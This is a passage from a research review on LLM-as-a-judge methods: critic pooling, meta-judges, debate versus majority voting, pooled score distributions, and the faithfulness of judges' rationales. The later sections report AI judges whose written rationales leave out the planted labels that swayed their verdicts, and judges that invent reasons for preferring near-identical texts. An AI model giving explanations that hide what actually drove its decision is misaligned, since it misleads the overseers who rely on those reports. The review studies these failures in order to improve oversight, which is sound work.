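0.617 × 0.65 / (0.617 × 0.65 + 0.383 × 0.35) = 75%

Correlated errors would lower this figure, but the study didn't include such a rule, so its results don't show that the written judgments helped.

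Another of its experiments strengthens the doubt. A small Llama model acting as judge gave verdicts that were right 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. Of the verdicts GPT-4o selected from these, 67.8% were right. If the Llama model's verdicts were random, GPT-4o could have reached that figure by working out the better answer itself and keeping the verdicts that matched. A model that can do that could also write its own verdict, as some meta-judges do.

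### Objections that someone can check

Agreement among critics doesn't replace testing the claim. In *Refute-or-Promote*, a 2026 study of AI searches for security flaws, more than 80 agents, including some instructed to attack the claim, endorsed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A single empirical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

One of CriticGPT's comments was specific enough to test this way. A program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's full path started with that text. CriticGPT pointed out that users could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name. A programmer can create "/safedir2", put a file in it, and see whether the program opens it. The result doesn't depend on how many critics made the comment or how confident it sounded.

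When objections are slow to check, false ones can overwhelm the people checking them. The software project curl stopped paying rewards for security reports after AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, which meant maintainers were investigating at least 19 unconfirmed reports for every confirmed one.

The third critic in the worked example adds 0.144 flaws found and about 0.64 new objections to check. It is worth adding if missing the flaw is more than about 4.5 times as bad as having to check an objection, or about 36 times as bad if only one program in ten has a flaw. The critic is easily worth adding for most serious bugs when a test can check an objection in seconds, but often isn't when an expert needs two days to check a security report.

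Even precise objections to code can be hard to settle. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* points out that a project's existing tests may not cover the behaviour that a change adds. The specification may also leave the right result open. If it doesn't define the median of an empty list, two critics can make opposite objections, and no test can decide between them until someone chooses an answer.

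Pooling therefore works best when each objection identifies where the flaw is, an input that triggers it and the wrong result, and when the flaw is serious enough to justify the effort of reproducing it. A comment such as "the error handling could be more robust" gives an overseer nothing to reproduce, so the overseer can only count how many critics made similar comments, which amounts to taking a vote.

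## Meta-judges and debates among AI judges

In a filtered vote, no judge reads what another judge wrote. Two common alternatives are to have a meta-judge read several independent judgments and decide the result, and to have the judges read and answer one another in a debate. In a debate, a judge that missed the bug in the median function could learn about it from the judge that found it, but one judge could also talk another out of a correct verdict.

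Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested both methods with the same four models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B. The judges compared pairs of chatbot answers, 480 pairs from a benchmark called MT-Bench and 439 from another called CALM-Alignment. A debate ran as follows:

1. The judge scores both answers and explains its scores.
2. A critic reads this judgment, criticises it and gives its own assessment. Its instructions encourage it to disagree.
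3. The judge considers the criticism and either keeps or changes its scores.
4. The exchange continues for three rounds, and the judge's last scores decide the verdict.

The meta-judge instead received judgments from two to four judges in random order. In "select" mode it had to pick one of them, and in "conclude" mode it wrote its own. (The forecasting supervisors that picked the best forecast or wrote a new one worked in much the same way.)

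Ma and colleagues wanted to know whether these methods reduce the biases of single judges. They made a change to the prompt that shouldn't affect the verdict, and checked whether it did:

- For position bias, they swapped the order of the two answers.
- For verbosity bias, they made the second answer longer but not better.
- For bandwagon bias, they added a statement that most people prefer one of the answers.
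- For chain-of-thought bias, they asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict.

The consistency rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same after the change.

### Consistency after one round of debate

The table shows how often each judge kept its verdict on MT-Bench when the two answers swapped places.

| Judge | Critic | No debate | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
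| R1-Distilled-Qwen | R1-Distilled-Qwen | 77.2% | 69.6% | 70.2% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen | GPT-4o-mini | 77.2% | 62.1% | 64.2% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen | Llama-3.3-70B | 77.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2% | 59.4% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | 79.3% | 74.4% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 76.5% | 77.5% |
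| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |

The first round lowered consistency in all 72 comparisons, which covered every pairing and every bias on both benchmarks. The average drop was about eight percentage points, and it was largest for chain-of-thought bias (11 points) and smallest for bandwagon bias (4 points). By the third round, consistency had returned to its starting level in only two comparisons.

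DeepSeek-V3 had the highest position consistency on MT-Bench when judging alone, but it caused the largest fall in the table when used as a critic.

Meta-judges were much closer to single judges, at 1.4 points lower on average. Most of the loss came from pools of two judgments. For example, Llama's position consistency on MT-Bench fell from 81.4% to 75.4% when it wrote a conclusion from two other judges' texts. Pools of three or four did not differ significantly from a single judge overall. The best results were for position bias in conclude mode, where GPT-4o-mini's consistency on CALM-Alignment rose from 79.3% to 85.4% with all four judgments.

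That gain is weak evidence for conclude mode in general. With four judgments, position consistency improved by an average of 2.7 points across the three meta-judges and both benchmarks. This barely passes the usual 5% test (p = 0.046), and it is one of 24 such tests. Ma and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two modes overall. They didn't include a plain vote among the four judges, which might have reduced position bias just as much without using the written rationales.

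### Consistency and accuracy

A judge that called every pair a tie would have perfect position consistency but be useless. A change of verdict can also be an improvement, especially in the chain-of-thought test, where reasoning first may lead the judge to correct a mistake. CALM-Alignment includes human labels, but Ma and colleagues report only consistency, so their results don't show whether debate made the verdicts less accurate.

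The consistency rate also can't separate bias from noise. Suppose a debate randomly reverses the judge's verdict on one pair in six, independently in the original and swapped versions. If there are no ties, consistency falls from 77.2% to 62.1%, exactly the drop for R1-Distilled-Qwen with GPT-4o-mini as critic, even though the judge's preference for a particular position hasn't grown. Running each debate twice on the same prompt would have shown how much of the drop was noise.

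Noise of this kind seems likely because the critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree whether or not the judge was right, so its objection was poor evidence of an error. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) shows how much instructions can affect expressed disagreement. In debates on 50 opinion questions, models reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions and 10–19% under hostile ones.

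Qian's results also suggest that newer models may be less likely to change their answers. The debaters included three versions of GPT-5.6, and their last answers matched their first ones in more than 90% of comparisons. The four models that Ma and colleagues used date from 2024 and early 2025. But Qian's study used opinion questions, which have no correct answer, so it can't show whether the newer models would give up a wrong one.

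In another experiment by Ma and colleagues, the choice of critic made a large difference. The critic was an older Qwen model modified with PINE, which makes a model insensitive to the order of the answers. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's position consistency on MT-Bench rose to 83.1% after three rounds, compared with 79.3% without a debate. Results after three rounds were higher than the single judge's in three of four settings. A critic that makes similar objections in both answer orders may push the judge the same way each time, which would raise consistency whether or not the objections were right.

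Adding the same PINE model to a meta-judge's pool had little effect. In select mode, the meta-judges picked its judgment less often than expected by chance. Ma and colleagues suggest that the meta-judges preferred more compelling explanations, though the model's age may also have been a factor.

### Debate and majority voting

Other researchers have measured accuracy directly, mostly on questions with known answers rather than judging tasks. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks. The copies either voted immediately or read each other's answers for two to five rounds before voting. The table gives average accuracy, and the debate figure in each column is for the best of nine debate designs.

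| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, all seven | Qwen2.5-7B, without arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B, all seven | Llama-3.1-8B, without arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 70.5% | 62.0% | 60.2% |
| Best debate | 73.8% | 73.4% | 69.9% | 67.4% |
| Majority vote | 76.9% | 73.2% | 72.4% | 69.7% |

The vote beat the best debate with both models. With Qwen, though, the whole difference came from simple arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the best debate 84%. The two were equal on the other six benchmarks.

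One of the seven tasks resembles judging, since it uses human preferences between chatbot replies. Debate did slightly better than voting on this task in several designs, but every method scored between 44% and 54%. Results so close to chance are weak evidence about debates between competent judges.

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts. Suppose an agent has six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then sees five answers from agents with the same belief and adds one count for each. On average three of the five are right, so its expected belief is (6 + 3)/15, which is still 0.6. Four right answers would raise its belief to 0.67, and two would lower it to 0.53. The belief is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value.

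Debate can reduce the benefit of a vote if it makes agents agree without moving them towards the truth. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If debate makes them always agree but leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged, the majority is correct only 60% of the time.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. It therefore shows that debate can't improve expected accuracy through the counts alone, but it leaves open whether rationales could help. Choi and colleagues show the potential gain by testing an artificial rule that stops agents from abandoning a correct answer. The rule raised accuracy after five rounds of debate from about 71% to 83%, but using it requires knowing the correct answers.

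Later papers add ways to give truth more influence than error. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate improves expected accuracy when it takes account of agents' confidence, provided that confidence correlates with being right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) achieves the same effect by training models to criticise what they read more accurately. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) study debates between judges in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), they treat debate as inference about underlying concepts and prove conditions under which it beats a majority vote. The two theories are compatible because they make different assumptions about what agents learn from each other.

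### Correct answers in the minority

A debate can beat a vote only if it recovers correct answers that the vote would miss. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, break the gain into three parts:

gain over the vote = correct minority answers recovered + new correct answers − correct majority answers lost

Each part is a share of all questions. In one of their tests, four variants of a small Qwen model answered 300 questions. The initial majority was right on 72.3%, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%, so the debate could gain up to 11.7 points by adopting correct minority answers. After five rounds and a final judging step, accuracy was 76.3%. But by then the agents had converged, and at least one was right on only 76.3% of questions, so a later reader of their final answers would have found no correct minority answers.

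Ordinary debate also beat a vote with a similar computing budget, by 74.8% to 71.6% on average with Qwen3-4B and by 60.1% to 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B. Most of the Qwen gain comes from 60 questions about morality, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Without them, the gain shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. Zhao and colleagues don't conclude that debate is generally better than voting.

They also tested whether the agents respond to reasoning or only to other agents' answers. They removed all stated answers from correct and incorrect rationales, matched the rationales for length, and showed them to an agent. In all four combinations of model and benchmark, the agent favoured the right answer more after reading a correct rationale than after reading an incorrect one. So the text influences the agent even when it doesn't state the answer.

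This result alone doesn't show that the reader can tell good reasoning from bad. A completely gullible agent would also move towards the right answer after a correct rationale and away from it after an incorrect one. To show good judgment, an agent would have to move further for correct rationales than for incorrect ones.

As in the Delphi experiments, each round also gave the agents another chance to think. Using the same final judging step, Zhao and colleagues found 76.5% accuracy with the initial answers and 78.5% after three rounds. But they don't report a comparison in which the agents reconsidered alone.

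Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 multiple-choice questions. When the copies disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions.

| What each agent saw before answering again | Accuracy of single agents, disputed questions | Accuracy of majority vote, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answers only, no second attempt | 36.9% | 76.22% |
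| Nothing from other agents | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| The others' answers | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.35% |

Reading each other's reasoning made individual agents more accurate, but the majority vote was no more accurate than when each agent reconsidered alone. Reading the reasoning also used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, full debate corrected the majority on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. An agent that switches to another agent's correct answer improves its own score, but the vote already included that answer.

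Hao and colleagues also looked at the 487 cases in which an agent adopted another agent's answer after reading the others' reasoning, but had kept its own both when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only the others' answers. The agent went from wrong to right in 146 of these cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175. At least for these agents, reading the reasoning was no more likely to correct an error than to cause one.

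Copies of one model may learn less from each other than the models in a mixed panel, such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini in the forecasting experiment. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the questions here had fixed answers.

Some evidence from judging itself favours debate. According to *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), ChatEval, an early system in which judges with different roles debate an answer's quality, improved correlation with human judgments by roughly 10–16% over a single judge. However, a plain vote among several judges might have produced the same improvement.

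### A summariser and a vote on the answers

If judges abandon correct answers when they talk to each other, it may be safer to keep them apart and have one model read all their answers. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* tests this on multiple-choice questions. Eight models each answered with five prompts, which gave 40 answers with short justifications. A final step combined them, either by a vote or with a model that summarised some or all of the texts and chose an answer. The table compares the best vote with the best summariser result in the main experiment.

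| Benchmark | Best vote on answers | Best summariser |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 64.4% | 65.8% |
| CLadder (causal reasoning) | 81.6% | 81.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 76.2% | 76.5% |

The paper concludes that the textual reasoning is important, but these differences are tiny, and the vote did better on CLadder. Both columns also show the best of several versions, so small differences could come from choosing the best version after seeing the results.

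The strongest evidence for the summariser comes from AIME, where it reached 71.4% when given three well-chosen answers, seven points above the best vote. The summariser was Aya, a weak model that answered only 23–27% of these questions correctly by itself, when guessing would give 20%, so its own ability explains little of the gain. AceReason was better than Aya at answering the questions, but with AceReason as the summariser, the best of ten ways of choosing the input reached only 50.2%, far below the vote.

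The paper also gives results of up to 79.6% for four answers, but these are hard to trust. A version that always reads all 40 answers should have had the same input in all three comparisons, but it scored 74.6% in this one and 64.5% and 65.8% in the other two.

No comparison gave the summariser the answers without their justifications, so none isolates the effect of the rationales. The summariser also received each source's past accuracy, which the unweighted votes didn't use. The order of the texts affected the summariser's results too, though it wouldn't affect a vote. When AceReason read five answers to AIME questions without accuracy figures, it scored 52.4% if the most reliable sources came last and 50.0% if they came first.

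Grading the written answers to decide which ones to read worked badly. When GPT-5.2 graded them and the summariser read those from the five sources with the highest average grades, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 56.5%, compared with 76.5% when sources were chosen by how well their bare answers complemented each other. A source that writes good individual answers may add little to what the others already provide.

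### Pooling score distributions

Numerical aggregation can also use more information than the single score a judge reports. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it outputs one. Two judges may both answer 4 out of 5, one with nearly all its probability on 4 and the other with its probability split almost evenly between 4 and 5. Aggregating only the reported scores discards that difference, while aggregating the probabilities keeps it without requiring anyone to read a rationale.

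Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, combine these distributions in four steps:

1. Each of six small judges provides a probability for every allowed score.
2. A small neural network looks at the distributions and gives each judge a weight for the item in question. It learns to do this from examples that humans have scored.
3. For each score, the system takes the weighted geometric mean of the judges' probabilities, sharpens the result to favour the most likely scores, and rescales the numbers to add up to 1.
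4. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by these combined probabilities.

Suppose judge A gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 to scores of 3, 4 and 5, and judge B gives 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. They report scores of 4 and 3, which average 3.5. But A was confident, while B was nearly undecided between 3 and 4. With equal weights, the combined distribution gives 4 a probability of 0.86, and the final score is 3.9.

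The test measured how closely each method's ranking of outputs matched the human ranking, using a correlation where 1 means the same order. It covered ten combinations of dataset and scoring scale.

| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Distributions pooled with equal weights | 0.304 |
| Distributions pooled with fixed weights that allow for shared errors | 0.341 |
| Best single judge for each combination | 0.341 |
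| JudgeMoE | 0.383 |

Only the gain over equal weights is statistically significant here. With six more combinations, JudgeMoE also significantly beat the best single judge, by 0.039, although an overseer wouldn't know in advance which judge was best. Its 0.025 lead over the fixed weights could be due to chance.

Each judge's expected score, the average of its possible scores weighted by their probabilities, may provide most of the benefit of the full distribution. A version of the system that received only the reported scores reached 0.263. Adding expected scores raised this to 0.367, and adding further measures of uncertainty raised it only to 0.378. Both additions still require access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

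The method doesn't remove shared errors. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.78, so by the earlier formula the six judges were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Adding a good judge can also make the result worse. COMET, a specialised measure of translation quality, had a correlation of 0.433 with human scores on its own, but JudgeMoE's correlation was only 0.162 after COMET was added to its pool.

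Liu and colleagues leave natural-language explanations for future work, so there is no direct test of whether rationales would add useful information to the distributions. The distributions help mainly with the first of an overseer's four needs, a sign that a verdict may be wrong. A wide spread suggests an item needs a closer look, but judges that share an error may all be confident.

The other three needs depend on information that a distribution doesn't contain. In the median example, the distributions might show that one judge was certain of a 3 and the others certain of an 8, but not that the function fails on lists of even length. They also can't show whether a judge preferred an answer for its accuracy or its length, or whether two judges that both answered 0.8 had read the same poll. If the other four judges give a score of 3 almost no probability, its probability in the geometric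 mean will also be close to zero unless the network gives most of the weight to the judge that found the bug.

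## What the rationale shows when the verdict is wrong

When one judge scores a function 3 and four others score it about 8, an overseer would like to use the rationales to tell who is wrong. That works only if judges' reasons for wrong verdicts differ recognisably from their reasons for correct ones.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) directly compared rationales for right and wrong verdicts. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of chatbot replies in English (just over half), French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, a human annotator chose the better reply or a tie on five criteria (relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality) and wrote two or three sentences about each decision. Twelve AI judges, from the small Phi-4-mini to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the same, writing each rationale before its verdict. In one version they covered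 all five criteria in a single response, and in the other they gave a separate response for each.

Asking for rationales didn't reliably improve the verdicts. It raised the average macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the three possible verdicts) by 1.4 points with a single response and lowered it by 1.5 points with separate ones. For the seven judges that most reliably returned a usable verdict, the changes were 0.0 and −2.0 points, respectively. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives a more favourable result, but for consistency rather than agreement with people. Its judges generally became less consistent when they had to answer without an explanation, though a few of the strongest were unaffected.

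### Rationales for right and wrong verdicts

Here a verdict is wrong if it differs from the annotator's. All rows except the first are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | One response, right | One response, wrong | Separate responses, right | Separate responses, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 30.8 | 35.3 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| Similarity to the human rationale | 62.3 | 54.4 | 62.2 | 52.7 |
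| Coverage of the human reasons | 35.9 | 21.0 | 38.9 | 23.1 |
| Contradiction of the human reasons | 7.1 | 12.9 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| Self-consistency | 77.1 | 65.8 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Human-label agreement | 77.1 | 18.2 | 75.7 | 17.3 |

Rationales for wrong verdicts were slightly longer and less like the human ones in both versions. But an overseer with a new item has no human rationale to compare with. The lower similarity is also partly inevitable, since an argument for reply A usually has less in common with an argument for reply B than with another argument for A.

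Rationale length can be measured without a reference, but a gap of about four words between rationales for right and wrong verdicts doesn't help much in judging a single rationale. Some of the gap may come from the mix of criteria. Annotators called 95% of pairs tied on safety, so a judge that finds both replies harmless is usually right and needs few words to explain why.

The last two rows depend on a small natural language inference (NLI) language model, which estimates whether one text implies another. The model infers from each rationale which reply the judge preferred. Self-consistency measures how often this inferred verdict matches the judge's actual verdict, and human-label agreement measures how often it matches the annotator's. The two measures are identical when the judge's verdict is right. An inferred verdict can't match both the judge and the annotator when they disagree, so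 the low human-label agreement for wrong verdicts follows mostly from the definition.

The drop in self-consistency looks more useful, because an overseer could compute it for any new item. Suppose a judge is wrong 30% of the time and the overseer flags every rationale that doesn't seem to match its verdict. Based on the figures for a single response, about 39% of the flagged verdicts would be wrong, compared with 27% of the rest. The flag would be a weak warning, but it would take almost no extra effort to produce.

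The gap in self-consistency between rationales for right and wrong verdicts disappeared when people, rather than an NLI model, read them. Members of the research team read 390 of the judges' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without the instruction or the replies, and identified the preferred reply. They recovered the judge's verdict from 85% of the rationales for right verdicts and 87% of those for wrong ones. From the rationales for wrong verdicts, they recovered the annotator's verdict only 2% of the time. They rarely noticed reasoning that contradicted its own conclusion (1.8%). The gap therefore probably reflects the NLI model's difficulties more than any weakness in the arguments.

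One example shows how convincing a rationale for a "wrong" verdict can be. A user asked about the unique selling points of an online survey tool. The annotator preferred reply A for its richer detail, but Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred B because A presented general benefits of online software as if they were unique to the product. The rationale contains no obvious error, and some readers would agree with it. Only one annotator labelled each pair, with a later review, so some of the "wrong" verdicts are probably defensible. That would make the rationales for right and wrong verdicts look more alike than they would with more reliable labels.

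The human test was also narrower than an overseer's task. The readers had to identify the verdict a rationale supported, not decide whether that verdict was right, and they couldn't check the rationale's claims against the replies. But having more to read doesn't guarantee better judgment. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which students judged AI answers to mathematics problems correctly 81% of the time with the AI's justification and 84% without it.

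Mikhailov and colleagues report several limits to automatic checking:

- The NLI model matched the human readers on only 72% of the judges' rationales, while two human readers matched each other on 92%.
- Its agreement with the readers ranged from 54% for Qwen3-32B's rationales to 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so a low self-consistency score may mean only that the model misread the judge.
- In Yoruba it recovered the annotators' verdicts from just 56% of their own rationales. It inferred a preference for A from all 13 that called B the best in every respect. The team left Yoruba out of these measures.
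- Nobody has checked the coverage and contradiction scores against human judgments.

### Substantive reasons and generic ones

A reader might do better to look for a specific, substantive reason than a coherent one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, graded rationales this way for seven judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each item pairs a correct answer with a version containing one planted error. The error is an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, a claim without its proper hedging, or a missing condition, such as an exception to a legal rule.

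Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the rationales. A rationale passed if it identified the planted error, and failed if it only called one answer more accurate or complained about something else. Under a second version of the instructions, for benchmarks without planted errors, a rationale passes if it names a specific and substantive difference, such as a factual mistake or missing information. It fails if it offers only generic praise or surface properties such as conciseness, formatting or a confident tone.

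Of 700 rationales for right verdicts, 622 passed. A person checked all 78 failures and thought ten should have passed, most of them about missing conditions. The person also agreed with all 42 passes in the sample. The person could see the grader's decisions, so these checks may be too favourable to it.

Across the seven judges, the share of rationales that passed correlated with overall accuracy at 0.75, which narrowly misses the usual 5% test with so few judges. The relationship also depends on what the judge has to notice or ignore:

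| Accuracy when ... | Rank correlation with rationale grade |
|---|---|
| the bad answer has an invented fact | 0.83 |
| the bad answer reverses a logical relation | 0.85 |
| the bad answer overclaims | 0.63 |
| the bad answer omits a condition | −0.56 |
| the answers have a more polished style | 0.56 |
| the bad answer is about twice as long | 0.90 |
| the answers swap places | 0.85 |

Judges that were more accurate overall tended to be less accurate on items with a missing condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 97% of all items but only 86% of these, while GPT-4o-mini was right on 71% overall and 95% of these. Deleting a condition makes the bad answer shorter, and GPT-4o-mini was also the judge most easily misled by length, so it may have reached the right verdict for a poor reason, by picking the longer answer.

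These results support using rationale grades to choose between judges, at least for some kinds of error. They don't show that the grades separate a given judge's right verdicts from its wrong ones, because Li and colleagues graded only rationales for right verdicts, and the grader knew which answer was correct. A grader who didn't know the answer could still flag generic reasons, but would have passed Gemini's objection to the survey reply, which was specific and substantive.

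A judge can also notice that something is wrong but misidentify the fault. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge detected 257 of 300 faults in the work of AI agents but named the wrong type for 74 of them.

### Planted labels

All these measures concern what a rationale contains, not whether it faithfully describes how the judge decided. To test faithfulness, researchers usually leave the texts unchanged, add a label that shouldn't matter, and check whether the verdict changes and whether the judge mentions the label.

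*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on labelled pairs of texts, 100 from a dataset of factual explanations and 100 from a dataset of creative writing. The labels might date one text to 1950 and the other to 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels and measured the change in how often the judge chose the first text.

On factual explanations, the dates changed GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, but its rationales never mentioned them. Claude 3 Haiku's choices changed by 71 points on creative writing, and its rationales didn't mention the dates either. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B were exceptions on factual explanations, mentioning the dates in 46% and 57% of their rationales. Their choices still changed by 37 and 32 points, slightly more than GPT-4o's.

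Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it influenced the choice either. When the labels gave the authors' ethnicity, the same two judges mentioned the labels in 25% and 46% of rationales on factual explanations, but their choices changed by only 0 and 3 points.

A rationale that leaves out a label isn't always unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a planted hint. The judges here had to give a concise reason, which can't list every influence. AI judges are also unreliable at detecting whether a model mentions a hint. In that paper's check, one found only 31% of the mentions that human annotators had found. But if swapping two dates reverses a verdict and the rationale discusses only clarity, the rationale has left out something that decided the result.

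### Reasons for a difference that isn't there

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) also changed only the labels, but mostly used pairs of summaries that were almost equal in quality, both written by the same language model. When two people checked 100 pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. A judge that gives a reason for strongly preferring one of these summaries is probably inventing that reason.

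Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged the pairs under several conditions:

- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: the labels "LLM" for summary 1 and "TradML", meaning an older summarising program, for summary 2. (The second label is false for these pairs.)
- Flip: the same labels the other way round.
- Placebo: labels that look credible but carry no information.
- Reveal-After: flipped labels first, then the original ones.

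The target is cue invariance. For fixed texts X and any irrelevant cue C, a judge should satisfy

P(verdict | X, C) = P(verdict | X)

and the measurable features of its explanation should stay the same on average too. Since only C changes, any systematic difference is an effect of the cue.

Tapwal and colleagues compared a direct verdict with two remedies. In the first, the judge evaluates accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the second, called Proof-Before-Preference, it works in stages:

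1. It writes notes on both summaries for each criterion and quotes the passages that support them. It may not state a preference.
2. The system locks the notes, so the judge can't revise them.
3. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
4. The combined scores give the verdict, and the final justification must refer to the notes.

The table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1, first without labels and then with the labels of the Truth condition.

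| Judge | Direct verdict | Fixed criteria | Locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.0% → 100% | 9.7% → 68.0% | 3.4% → 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0% → 86.0% | 11.0% → 66.0% | 3.7% → 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.0% → 100% | 20.6% → 92.0% | 9.3% → 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% → 75.0% | 16.8% → 86.7% | 5.8% → 6.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51.0% → 100% | 14.2% → 80.5% | 5.0% → 5.1% |

Judges that gave a direct verdict never called a tie, although the prompt allowed it. Judges that used fixed criteria called many ties when there were no labels, but most of those ties disappeared once labels were added, and the shift towards summary 1 was even larger than with direct verdicts. Locked notes almost eliminated the shift.

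When the labels were flipped, 75–100% of direct verdicts still favoured summary 1, although a simple preference for the label "LLM" should have moved them to summary 2. With placebo labels, four of the five judges also favoured summary 1, while Qwen favoured summary 2. A preference for whichever summary comes first could produce such results, but the order was supposed to be random. The labels changed the verdicts, but the judges may not have been acting on what the labels meant.

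The evidence about the explanations is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues report that when the verdict stayed the same, the explanation changed by an average of 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, that implies a cosine similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6, as if the explanations had nearly opposite meanings, which is hard to believe of two comments on the same summaries. They also scored whether each explanation's wording was closer to the favoured label or to the other one. The highest value was about 0.43, below the 0.5 that random choices would average.

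Two tests of style give clearer results. In the first, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, and in the second, they made its tone more assertive without changing the facts.

| Method | Shift towards padded summary | Explanations matching the padding | Shift towards assertive summary | Explanations matching the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4–11 points | 30–55% | 4–11 points | 48–67% |
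| Fixed criteria | 9–14 points | 48–70% | 8–14 points | 50–70% |
| Locked notes | 0–2 points | 15–26% | 0–2 points | 18–26% |

Judges may describe padding as detail and assertiveness as precision. Criteria such as completeness and fluency may even make this easier, because judges can cite them when length or tone influenced the verdict.

### Evidence before any preference

Locking the notes is stricter than asking a judge to reason first, because a judge that reasons first can still name its favourite in the first sentence and use the rest to justify it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that when the verdict follows a reasoning field, the judge commits to an answer in the reasoning and the verdict only copies it. The printed prompt for fixed criteria in the summary experiment is looser still. It names the four criteria, but its output format has no place for scores and puts the verdict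 before the explanation. A stricter version might have done better.

The success of the locked notes also calls for some caution. Without labels, between 82% and 94% of their verdicts were ties. Ties are right for near-identical summaries, but these tests don't show whether the method can still identify a clearly better one. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and much larger models may behave differently.

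A simpler remedy for labels is to remove them before judging. The locked-notes prompt left them visible, so the judge could still have chosen its quotations to suit a label. Length and tone are harder for an overseer to remove, so the method would be most useful for those.

Related methods aim mainly at stable scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that locking the scoring guide reduces inconsistency without training. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) combines structured criteria and evidence from the text with calibration against human scores. A more stable score is useful, but it doesn't make the rationale faithful. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that cue invariance doesn't either.

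### A real flaw and the real reason

An unfaithful rationale can still point to a real flaw. Suppose a judge rejects a function because a label attributes it to a beginner, then justifies the verdict by writing that the function crashes on an empty list. If the function does crash, the programmer can fix it, regardless of what led to the rejection. A faithful rationale can also give a bad reason, as when a judge accurately reports that it preferred a text because it dated from 2025.

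Different uses of a rationale need different properties:

| Use | Must the claims be true? | Must the rationale be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a flaw in the thing judged | Yes | No |
| Pool the evidence that several judges cite | Yes | No |
| See whether two verdicts rest on the same evidence | No | Yes |
| Predict how a judge will treat new items | No | Yes |
| Flag a verdict as probably wrong | No | No |

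The second and third rows are easy to confuse. If two judges cite different polls, an overseer can check both polls and make a new forecast from them, even if neither judge used the poll it cited. But if the overseer keeps the judges' probabilities and treats them as independent, each judge must have relied on the poll it cited. Otherwise both may have relied on the same unmentioned article, in which case the combined forecast will be too confident.

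A warning sign only has to correlate with error, so it needs neither property. Extreme confidence predicted worse forecasts in the ACE tournament, whether or not it caused them. The *PRIMEAPE* results are discouraging mainly for using rationales as warning signs, because readers found the judges' arguments just as clear when the verdicts were wrong. The results do not show whether a rationale for a wrong verdict might still contain a true and useful observation.

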